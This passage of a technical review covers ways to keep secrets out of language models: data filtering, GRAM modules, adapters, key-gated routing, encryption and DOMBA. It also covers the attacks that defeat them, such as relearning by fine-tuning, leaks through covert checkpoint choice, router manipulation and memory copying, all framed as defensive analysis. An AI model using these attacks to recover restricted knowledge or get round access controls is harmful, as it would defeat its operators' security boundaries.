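Tiwari and colleagues define non-interference by comparing two training datasets. Their definition doesn't cover secrets about the architecture or the training method, such as A. Suppose the laboratory uses the batch-size trick on all its models, including the engineering agent's. No document in $d_0$ mentions the trick, but the trick is part of $c$, and a laboratory that used the opposite trick would end up with different weights.

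An attacker who can only send prompts would probably learn little from this. Someone with the model's files might learn more, because a checkpoint often comes with a record of its training settings. A secret architecture would be even harder to hide, since nobody can run a model without knowing how its layers fit together. B could leak more gradually. The proportions in a data recipe affect which kinds of text a model predicts well, so an attacker could measure how well it predicts text from each likely source and estimate the mix.

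The laboratory could train the uncleared variant with only published methods and accept a weaker model. Or it could use its secret methods and keep the model's files from anyone without clearance. The second option protects A against prompting but no longer guarantees protection against someone with access to the weights.

Staff can also carry a secret into $c$. Someone who knows C will choose settings for the uncleared variant with C in mind, even if they never mention it. Picking one of 16 checkpoints passes on at most four bits, which is far too little to convey thousands of experiment logs but enough to convey whether A says "double" or "halve", since that takes only one bit. An outsider could rarely decode such a choice unless they had agreed on a code with the person who made it.

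Ratings are a bigger risk. If researchers with clearance for C grade thousands of the variant's answers during training, they will tend to reward good experimental advice, and some of that advice will be good because of C. The laboratory could have people without clearance do the grading instead. Tiwari and colleagues apply a similar rule in their system, where the component that selects modules for a user may rely only on data that user can access.

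### How much a filter keeps out

The laboratory can sort most of its documents by origin. If the work on A sits in a restricted folder, software can leave that folder out of $d_0$ without reading it. But somebody may have pasted the trick into a chat message or a code comment, and only a search by content would find that. Research on data filtering mostly deals with the larger problem of removing a whole subject from text collected on the web.

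In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack knowledge of biology that someone could misuse. They used a language model to extract a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter dropped any training document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored about half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents.

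O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so they removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

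They then tried to undo the filtering. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' scores, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, the method that disrupts a model's activations on unwanted material. This is what we would expect from the non-interference argument, because the accidental unlocking that threatens a learned gate can't happen if the weights contain nothing to unlock.

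A stronger attack trained the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with safeguards added after training. But the attacker supplies the knowledge in this test, so it measures how hard it is to teach the model the subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if a suitable dataset were available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who doesn't know a secret like A can't make the dataset at all, because writing training examples that state the trick requires knowing it.

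Other results vary considerably with the filter and the measure. Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reports a 33% drop in accuracy, relative to chance, on a test of harmful capabilities. In the discussion thread *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds the positive results from both teams hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. The largest of its models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. To regain the unfiltered model's performance by fine-tuning, an attacker needed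 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This result for document filtering is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because Rathi and Radford used smaller models and measured how well they predict text instead of how well they answer questions.

### What slips through, and what the gap reveals

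No content-based filter is perfect. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but the model would lose some of its other knowledge.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure, because some passages teach a model far more than others, and a filter could catch nearly everything but miss those passages. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that traces a model's abilities back to its training data. In one experiment, the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model was fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, most of them about the removed subject. Leaving out the most influential 10% of these tokens raised the model's error on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared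 with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses. In the case of A, a single missed example contains the whole secret.

A content filter also creates a subtler problem for non-interference, because the data it leaves depends on the material it was built to remove. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, drew their list of filter terms from that material. This dependence doesn't matter in biology, where nobody is hiding which subject is off limits. But if the laboratory removed everything about batch sizes from its general data, the engineering agent's model would know a lot about learning rates and little about batch sizes. That gap would reveal the topic of A, just as a selective refusal does. It would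 be safer to leave public textbooks unfiltered and search only the laboratory's own documents for stray copies of A.

Training a model against the secret would be worse. For A, it would require training on the secret, so $s$ would be back among the inputs, and an oddly low probability for "double the batch size" would give the attacker a good hint. Such training helps when the aim is to make a subject hard to relearn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined ordinary training on filtered data with steps that push the model away from medical knowledge. To bring a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone.

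The laboratory also has to keep out text written by models that know its secrets. For example, O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to rewrite the biology documents with false content. They hoped that training their filtered models on the result would make them even more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. The team suspects that the models learned what a correct answer tends to look like, since false statements shouldn't teach true facts.

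The research agent normally writes to help people, by reviewing code, commenting on training plans and summarising results, and its advice will reflect A even where it never states the trick. If this text goes into the general data for the next engineering model, that model may learn to prefer the same schedules as the agent. The laboratory should label everything the agent writes as belonging to compartment A, unless someone has checked it.

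### When the secret is in the prompt

Suppose the laboratory has done all this correctly, and then a training run fails. The engineering agent opens the configuration file to find out why and reads that the batch size doubles at the midpoint of the run. The agent now has A, although its weights still contain nothing about it.

The non-interference argument assumes that the contribution $z$ does not depend on the secret. If a prompt or file contains the secret, the guarantee still applies to the model's weights but no longer applies to its output.

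O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models did well when they could read the abstract, so a model that was never trained on a subject can still use a clear description of it. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

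Ignorance can make a leak more likely. A model that never learned A can't recognise the line in the configuration file as sensitive, and might copy it into a bug report for an outside supplier. Rathi and Radford's results are only partly reassuring. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. After refusal training, the models with token removal declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The laboratory might therefore be able to teach a variant to be careful with a broad unfamiliar subject, but the variant might still miss one line about batch sizes because it looks like ordinary engineering.

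The protection has to come from the software that decides which files an agent can open. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage for a provider that keeps its weights private, because the provider can give the model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only while it works for trusted users. The laboratory has to block the engineering agent's access to runs that use A, or the service that launches those runs has to hide the relevant settings. C is harder to protect this way because no single log reveals it, so people may share logs freely, and an agent can read far more of them than a person would.

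Information that an agent reads can also end up in its successor's weights. If the laboratory trains the next engineering model on records of the current agent's work, the configuration file becomes part of $d_0$.

### Working the secret out

A model can also learn something that none of its training documents states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the place in question, and the distances included some random error. The model was then asked which city "City 50337" was, and it named the right one (Paris, for example) 56% of the time. Its prompt contained none of the distances, and it did not write out any reasoning.

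Another of their experiments is closer to C. They trained models on the results of individual tosses of a biased coin and then asked about the bias. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses for 90% confidence, so a single example is of little use. The models' answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. If a few thousand of the laboratory's experiment logs end up in the general data, a model might learn a pattern from them that no researcher has written down. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to remove the evidence for a conclusion as well as the documents that state it.

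Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time could do this in situations that matter for safety. Their models often failed on more complicated patterns, and each was trained on a dataset built to contain many relevant examples. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested, and both models are now old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models could describe a behaviour they had been trained to show, which is another case of inferring a general pattern from separate examples.

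Filtered models can also fill gaps in their knowledge from neighbouring subjects. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a wide margin of error (13 to 60%). The gap between them therefore widened with size, but the filtered models still got better at the task the filter was meant to prevent. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins closed the remaining gap for about $80 at most. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* likewise concludes that such models retain some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

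How far this threatens a secret depends on whether other information gives clues to it. A random ten-token key has no connection to the public data, so an attacker using a model that never saw the key can only guess. The same is true of a project's code name or an unannounced release date chosen at random. A separate variant protects facts like these completely, as long as its premises hold.

A research idea is different, because it works for reasons that other people can discover. The public literature has much evidence about how batch size affects training, and a capable model might suggest the trick unprompted, without knowing that the laboratory uses it or that it works. But the engineering agent can launch training runs, so it could try doubling and halving on a small model and compare the results. This would not violate non-interference, because the experiment would come out the same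 whatever the laboratory's documents contained, but the laboratory would still lose its advantage.

B lies somewhere in between. A model can't work out the recipe's exact percentages by reasoning if some of them were arbitrary, but it might find another mix that works just as well. C should be the hardest to rediscover, because its value comes from thousands of experiments, and someone would have to rerun the ones that a good model couldn't predict.

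To check how exposed it is, the laboratory could have someone with clearance regularly ask the uncleared variant for ways to improve a training run and see whether A is among its suggestions. If it is, restricting A achieves less than the laboratory thinks. The tester would have to keep the result from the people who train the variant, since any change they made in response would bring A into $c$.

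## Can one training run yield models that are truly separate?

Roland and colleagues propose Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method for getting several model variants from one training run. They developed it mainly at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. How separate the variants are depends on what the weights outside the deletable modules have learned and on what happens to the modules.

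### How GRAM keeps subjects apart

Language models usually consist of a stack of layers, each with a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps one large core block in every layer and adds a small block of extra neurons for each restricted subject. The extra blocks for one subject, taken across all layers, form its module. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to such a layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

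where $E_1$ is the core block and the other $E_i$ belong to the modules. Each $m_i$ is a switch with the value 0 or 1, and the core's switch is always 1. In the invented laboratory, the research agent's model would have the switch for A on and those for B and C off.

Training starts from random weights and requires a subject label for each text. On restricted text, the matching module makes the prediction together with the general weights, which are all the weights outside the modules. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time. On general text, the general weights always learn, and the software sometimes switches on a random module. This teaches the model to handle general text equally well with or without the modules.

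The labels determine which module is used during training. Afterwards, developers delete the modules that a user may not draw on. At neither stage does the model itself select which module to use.

Freezing the general weights less often makes the model better at the restricted subject when its module is present, but also leaves more knowledge of that subject in the model when the module is removed.

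### How well the removal works

Roland and colleagues measure results with the compute ratio, which expresses a model's performance as a share of an ordinary model's training. Let $\ell(M,D)$ be the loss of model $M$ on subject $D$, a measure of how badly it predicts text on that subject. The baseline $M_{\text{BL}}$ is an ordinary model trained on all the data, and $L_D^{-1}$ converts a loss into the training step at which the baseline reached it. Then

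$$\text{CR}(M,D)=\frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{BL}},D)\big)}.$$

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the model keeps and low for those it loses. It rarely gets near 0, because general language skills help predict any text.

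In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million weights on two million computer-written children's stories covering 48 topics. They restricted four of the topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras. They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it for 75 steps on 128 passages from each topic it was supposed to lack.

| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
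|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering, one model per profile | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fully fine-tuned copies of a filtered model | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix, separate blocks without a shared core | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models had nothing to recover, so they must have risen from 0.78 to 0.87 by learning the topics from the attacker's passages. GRAM rose by the same amount. MaxEnt trains a finished model to give every possible next token equal probability on restricted text. The attack undid almost all of this, which suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. DEMix did badly because each block had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data.

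A second experiment used models with 800 million weights and more realistic data. The general data contained 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted data contained about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues processed the general papers the same way as the restricted ones, so that differences in score would reflect the subject rather than the formatting.

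GRAM and LoRA adapters both came close to data filtering on every measure, and both withstood an attack with about half a million tokens of restricted text. The MaxEnt model again recovered most of the ability it had seemed to lose. This attack was much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran against their filtered models, which used 305 million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to bring back some of the ability even in filtered models.

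GRAM had a clear advantage over the adapters when a user had clearance for several subjects. With all four modules on, it predicted virology as well as it did with only the virology module on. Adding the adapters together made them worse on every subject. An agent with clearance for both A and C would need this kind of combination.

The last experiment tested models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and kept only virology. As the models grew, GRAM, adapters and filtering all fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects, and the attack recovered less. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by getting better at language in general, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject. The increased resistance to the attack is partly due to the test design, because the attack stayed the same size while the models'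 training data grew.

Even when the ratio falls, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out. The ratio can fall because the baseline improves with size too. Their two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion weights GRAM's virology score departed from the trend, a departure they attribute to its training settings.

These models were trained only to predict text. Nobody has yet established how to train a GRAM model to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

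### When some of the labels are missing

GRAM may work better than data filtering when the labels are poor. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier found 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but that more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Roland and colleagues tested the methods with half the labels removed. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, so their shared weights learned the restricted subjects from it, and the compute ratio for those subjects was 0.85. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module switched on, and its ratio was 0.60. The likely reason is that labelled virology papers first make the virology module good at virology. The module then contributes most to predicting unlabelled virology papers, so it also learns the most from them.

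This would help the laboratory with C, since some of the thousands of experiment logs are bound to be mislabeled. It may do little for A. The test removed labels at random, but a stray copy of A would probably be somewhere unusual, such as a chat message, and a module trained on one sentence might not absorb it.

The idea comes from earlier work, including a method by Shilov and colleagues that reserves some of a model's neurons and attention heads for the restricted subject. Labelled restricted text updates only this reserved part, and the developers set it to zero after training. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the baseline's level. Restoring a model trained with the strictest data filter also took 92 million tokens, but restoring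 one treated with a standard unlearning method took only 13 million. Training on general knowledge took about 6% more computation.

### Does deleting the module delete its influence?

A model that scores like one trained on filtered data may still contain the secret. Non-interference requires the remaining weights to be the same whatever the restricted text contained, and GRAM as tested doesn't meet this requirement. Roland and colleagues don't claim that it does, and describe GRAM as an approximation of data filtering.

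Training updated the general weights on 30% of the restricted batches in the children's stories experiment and on half of them in the 800-million-weight model. Training for the larger model also sampled virology documents at about three times their share of the data. If each document came up three times, with an even chance of updating the general weights each time, the chance that it never updated them is one in eight.

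Even if the general weights were frozen on all restricted text, that text could still influence them indirectly. When the software switches on a random module during general training, the module affects the prediction, and the general weights adjust to what it learned from restricted text. Full separation would require both freezing the general weights on restricted text and keeping the modules off during general training. The model would then probably be less capable with its modules on and less stable when someone switches them on or off.

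Shilov and colleagues close both connections for text with a definite label, but text with an uncertain label still trains the whole model with the reserved part switched on. In one of their experiments, which separated Spanish from English, three quarters of the English text had an uncertain label even when every Spanish text was labeled correctly.

How much this matters depends on the secret. For virology, the compute ratio suggests little specialist knowledge remains. For A, an average over thousands of documents can't show whether the general weights have memorised one sentence. The laboratory would need a test for individual facts, such as Deeb and Roger's retraining attack.

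*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents NULLs, a concurrent method that is closer to this case. It stores many individual facts in removable weights. Roland and colleagues think GRAM may isolate knowledge better because it limits how much the shared weights learn from restricted text, but no direct comparison has settled this.

LoRA adapters have a simpler structure. The base model trains only on general data and stays frozen while each adapter trains, so if the data is labeled correctly, restricted data can't influence the base model. An agent that gets only the base model therefore has a truly separate variant.

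### One adapter for each compartment

Tiwari and colleagues start from a public model and train one adapter on each compartment's data alone. When someone uses the system, it picks the most relevant adapters, usually three, from those the user is cleared for. It runs a copy of the model with each one and combines the predictions, giving more weight to the adapters that have best predicted the user's text so far.

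Even the choice of adapters can leak information. Many modular models use a learned router, a small network trained on all the data to decide which module handles an input. If the laboratory trained its router on A, B and C, the contents of A could affect whether a question goes to B's adapter or C's. A user without clearance for A would then see answers that depend on A, even though A's adapter never ran.

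Tiwari and colleagues therefore don't train a router. One of their methods computes a vector for each compartment using BERT, a public model that turns text into vectors. It compares the user's text only with the vectors of compartments the user may access, so the others can't affect the result.

Tiwari and colleagues' faster method seems to fall short of the non-interference they claim for it. It first clusters the vectors of all compartments, including those closed to the user. For each request, it finds the cluster nearest to the user's text and searches only the accessible compartments in that cluster. It recomputes the centre of each cluster without the closed compartments, but keeps the original clusters. A change in B's data could therefore split A and C into different clusters, and a user cleared for only A and C might get a different pair of adapters. The leak would be tiny, and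 the laboratory could avoid it by using the slower method, which adds no noticeable delay for up to tens of thousands of compartments.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-2 and comments from 50 Reddit forums, each treated as a compartment. Tiwari and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity averaged 55.5 for the public model and 29.8 for an insecure model trained on all the forums. When the user had access to one forum, the adapters reduced perplexity by 11.5% on average compared with the public model. When the user had access to all 50, they reduced it by about 38%, compared with 48% for the insecure model. On code from 79 repositories, using a different model, the adapters reduced perplexity by 44 to 62%, compared with about 75% for insecure training.

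When the user could access most of the forums but not the one a text came from, the improvement was only slightly smaller than when that forum was included. This doesn't violate non-interference, since the closed forum had no influence on the answer. But closing one compartment achieves little if the open ones contain similar knowledge, which could well be true of C's experiment logs.

### A key that selects an adapter

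Tiwari and colleagues assume that other software has already determined what the user may access. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) use a key in the prompt instead. Their system, LOCKET, is unrelated to He and colleagues' refusal adapters of the same name.

In the basic version, one adapter trains on private documents and another on the same documents with names and other personal details masked. The key is a string of 20 random letters and digits, with about 119 bits of entropy. The organisation adds it as a single token to its private tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The user puts the key at the start of the prompt, and a small trained router picks one adapter based on the model's activation at that position. The software then removes the key and generates the answer with that adapter.

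Text after the key, such as an instruction to ignore it, can't change the router's choice. In these models, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the router's input depends only on the first token and the fixed marker before it.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with 3,922 prompts that included jailbreaks, damaged keys, and keys in the wrong place. The router chose the intended adapter every time. It rejected a key with its last character missing, one with a Latin letter replaced by its Cyrillic lookalike, and all 80 prompts that contained the real key somewhere other than the start.

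Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary at the first position, and only the key opened the private adapter. This is much stronger evidence than the thirty wrong keys tried on each SudoLM model, because it covers every first token an attacker could send to this router. The result is for one model with one key, and they run the same check before releasing any router.

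The exact match comes from the tokenizer, which is ordinary software. If one character is wrong, the tokenizer doesn't produce the key's token, and the router receives an ordinary token instead. A lookup table could do the router's job just as well and wouldn't need to be tested on the whole vocabulary. The system can also use several keys, each for a different adapter, as the laboratory would need for A and B. But it activates only one adapter per request, so an agent cleared for both A and B would need another adapter trained on both.

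An answer can be unsafe even when the system chooses the right adapter. In one attack on Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker had to pick the real name in a court document from 50 candidates. The attack succeeded 29% of the time with the key and 12% without it, compared with 2% for random guessing. Context may explain some of the 12%, but the masked adapter was trained on the same documents. An attacker could also tell better than chance whether a particular document was in the masked adapter's training data, unless the adapter was trained with differential privacy. The laboratory could avoid both problems by giving users without a key only the base model.

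Replacing a stolen key is easier than with SudoLM, because the organisation only has to change the key's token and retrain the small router. Until then, a thief has the same access as the key's owner.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy say that an attacker with the model's weights would learn nothing about the key. This may be true, but an attacker who also has the private adapter doesn't need the key, because they can attach the adapter themselves and skip the router. The software uses the key to choose an adapter, but the adapter's weights are readable without the key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy limit their claims to attackers who can only send prompts and read the answers.

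### Absent, unloaded or switched off

Whether a module is secure depends on where it is. A module is absent if the machine that serves the user has no copy of it. It is unloaded if its file is on the machine but not loaded into memory. It is switched off if it is in the running model's memory but the software skips it. A learned router also needs access to its modules, and chooses between them based on the user's input. The table shows what an attacker could get from the module in each case, assuming the base model never learned the secret.

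| State of the module | Attacker who can send prompts | Attacker who can fine-tune | Attacker who can copy the machine's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unloaded | Nothing, unless the software loads it by mistake | Nothing, unless a training job can load it | The whole module |
| Switched off by ordinary software | Nothing, unless the switch fails | The knowledge, if a training job can turn the switch | The whole module |
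| Available to a learned router | The knowledge, if some input makes the router choose it | The knowledge, if training can change the router | The whole module |

GRAM can produce any of the first three states from the same training run. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dangerous modules before publishing a model's weights, so no published copy would contain them. They also suggest serving all users from one model and switching modules on only for authorised users. This saves memory but leaves every module on the server. The team found that gradually raising a module's switch from 0 to 1 restores its ability up to the baseline's level, so an intruder who can change that number can restore the ability without a key, jailbreak or fine-tuning.

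An unloaded module is safer against mistakes than one that is switched off, because a faulty switch can't activate a module that isn't loaded. But both are equally exposed to someone who can copy files, so the laboratory would have to keep the modules for A, B and C off any machine whose disk the engineering agent can read, including machines that hold backups.

GRAM makes separation difficult during training. A single run trains on all the secrets, and its checkpoints normally contain all the modules. If the engineering agent maintains that run, it has access to everything the finished variants will later separate. With adapters, the laboratory can instead train the shared base model first, let the engineering agent maintain that run, and then train each adapter on a machine the agent can't reach.

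### When encryption turns a key into separation

The laboratory could also encrypt each module's file, which means scrambling it with a key. With a sound modern method, nobody can feasibly recover the contents without the key, and a nearly correct key is no better than a random one. An attacker who copies the encrypted file gets nothing useful, so the module is almost as safe as if it were absent.

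Encrypting the module works only if the attacker can't reach the key. If the key is in a settings file on the same machine, anyone who can copy the module can probably copy the key too. A separate service should hold the key and release it only after checking who is asking. The agent never needs the key, because the software can decrypt the module on a protected machine and return only the answers.

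Encryption does not protect a module while it is in use, because the machine running it holds a decrypted copy in memory. If the engineering agent can inspect that memory while the research agent is using A's module, or save a checkpoint of the running model, it can obtain the module. The two agents therefore need separate machines, or at least strong isolation between their processes. The laboratory also has to delete the unencrypted checkpoints left over from training.

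Encryption can't protect knowledge outside the encrypted file. If GRAM's general weights learned part of A, encrypting A's module leaves that part in the model everyone uses. An adapter on a base model trained without A doesn't have this problem.

An encrypted module also differs from an absent one because someone who steals a copy can read it if the key leaks, even a year later.

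## What does each design cost, and which do developers use?

The usual objection to separate variants is that an organisation would need too many of them, because $N$ compartments allow up to $2^N$ clearance profiles. If the invented laboratory discovered a fourth secret, D, a cheaper way of running finished models, the number of possible profiles would double from eight to sixteen. Roland et al. give the same count for four subjects, and note that data filtering would need sixteen training runs while their modular method needs one. He et al. estimate that a company with $N$ paid features would need $2^N-1$ separate models, presumably because the original model can serve customers who have paid for everything.

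### How many models the laboratory needs

The laboratory needs a model for a profile only if some agent has that profile, so it needs two models for the engineering and research agents. If it adds an agent that manages the servers and clears it for A and D, it needs a third model, but still none for the other thirteen profiles. The number of models cannot exceed the number of users, since each user has one profile. The number also stays low when clearances are nested, meaning that anyone cleared for one level may also see everything below it. Four nested levels of secrets give only five profiles, including the one with no clearance.

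The laboratory can train fewer models than there are profiles. The research agent's model contains only general data and A, all of which the server agent may see, so the server agent could safely use that model too. The model lacks D, but D may be short enough for ordinary software to put in the server agent's prompt. The laboratory could therefore train a few models and give each agent the best one that contains only data the agent may see. Bhatt and colleagues rely on the same idea when they propose fine-tuning one model for each large group of users.

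Adapters reduce the number further, because the laboratory can train one for each compartment (four here) and combine them as needed. But Roland and colleagues found that adding adapters together made their model worse, so it may be worth training a separate adapter for a common combination such as A and D.

### The price depends on when the secret enters

Variants can share all the training that happens before the first restricted document appears. Let $P$ be the cost of training one model from start to finish, $k$ the number of variants, and $s$ the share of the cost that comes after that document. If each variant costs about the same from that point on, the total is

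$$P\,[1+(k-1)s].$$

The shares in this table are invented, but they show how much the timing matters.

| First restricted document appears | $s$ | Three variants | All sixteen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 1 | $3P$ | $16P$ |
| In the last tenth of training | 0.1 | $1.2P$ | $2.5P$ |
| In fine-tuning worth 1% of the total | 0.01 | $1.02P$ | $1.15P$ |

The first row is the case that Roland and colleagues call prohibitively expensive for frontier models. If the laboratory mixed B into the original training data, it needs a new run on filtered data to get a model without B. It could try unlearning instead, but most tested methods leave much of the knowledge recoverable. If the laboratory knows when B first appeared in training and kept a checkpoint from before then, going back to that checkpoint is cheaper.

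D is much easier to keep out, because the laboratory discovered it after its current models had finished training. The engineering and research agents' models already lack D, so the laboratory only has to train something new for the server agent, which may use D.

With a learned gate, the laboratory would have to add D to the model that every agent uses, train the model to withhold it, and test whether the locks on A, B and C still hold. Each new discovery would risk making the model leak secrets to uncleared agents, whereas with separate variants the laboratory can leave those agents' model unchanged.

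Adding a secret late doesn't necessarily make the model worse at using it. In Roland and colleagues' tests on models with 800 million weights, adapters trained on top of a filtered model did better on the permitted subjects than separate models that had learned those subjects during their own filtered training runs. However, nobody has shown that an adapter could learn something like C equally well.

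To keep this saving, the laboratory must train new adapters for each new base model, because an adapter works only with the base weights it was trained on. It must also keep all four secrets out of the new model's general data, including any records of its agents' work.

### When each variant has too little data

A separate variant can also be worse because it learns from fewer documents, as Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) argue in *DOMBA*. Their example is a model that trains on one department's emails and doesn't learn to write good emails for the whole organisation. Their alternative uses everyone's documents, but combines two models to suppress what only one of them has learned.

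They first divide the access levels at random into two groups and train a submodel on each. If no secret appears in both groups, each secret is missing from one submodel's training data. To produce a word, the system runs both submodels and chooses among the words to which both assign a high probability.

This requires a fair comparison of the two submodels' probabilities. A very confident model gives one token a high probability and all the others a low one, so a direct comparison would make the other tokens look suspiciously likely in the less confident model. Segal and colleagues therefore divide each token's probability by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. Let $q_1(t)$ and $q_2(t)$ be the resulting relative probabilities for token $t$. The combined model gives $t$ a probability proportional to

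$$f\big(q_1(t),q_2(t)\big),$$

where $f$ is either the minimum or the harmonic mean, $2q_1q_2/(q_1+q_2)$, which is never more than twice the minimum.

Suppose the first submodel has learned A and the second has not. Where the next word should be "double" or "halve", the first gives "double" a relative probability of 1,000 and "halve" 10, while the second gives both words 10. The minimum is 10 for both, so the combined model doesn't favour either. The harmonic mean gives "double" about 20 and "halve" 10, which hints slightly at the secret. An ordinary average would give 505 and 10, which would make the secret obvious.

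The research agent is supposed to get A, so Segal and colleagues would also fine-tune its second submodel on A. Both submodels then favour "double", so the minimum preserves that answer.

They also prove a limit on leakage. Let $m$ be the factor by which the two submodels typically disagree about a token, again as a geometric mean over the vocabulary. With the minimum, a token's relative probability in the combined model is at most $\sqrt{m}$ times its value in either submodel. If the submodels typically disagree by a factor of 4, the limit is 2, and no other way of combining them could guarantee a lower one.

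In a 2024 preprint, Segal and colleagues test this on 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish and 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each dish or film as a separate access level. The first two columns of results give perplexity on new text that the user may access, where lower is better. The other two show how well an attack picks out secret phrases, such as the names of a film's actors, from a level the user may not access. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect attack.

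| Model | Recipes, perplexity | Films, perplexity | Recipes, attack | Films, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| One model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA recovered about nine tenths of what the separate models had lost. Segal and colleagues did not attack the separate models because they had not been trained on data from the closed levels.

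In another test, they planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each level's training data. The ordinary model trained on all the recipes ranked its planted phrase above all but about one in 23,000 phrases of the same length. DOMBA ranked it above all but one in seven, almost as if it had never been trained on the phrase.

Part of the loss for separate models probably comes from the experiment's design. The base model was OpenAI's first GPT, with 117 million weights, which Segal and colleagues chose because its training data was too old to cover the films. Each separate model was then trained on reviews of only one film, so it had little chance to learn how people write reviews in general, even though that knowledge isn't secret. In the laboratory, all variants would share the general data and start from a much stronger model, so they would lose only what they could have learned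 from the closed compartments.

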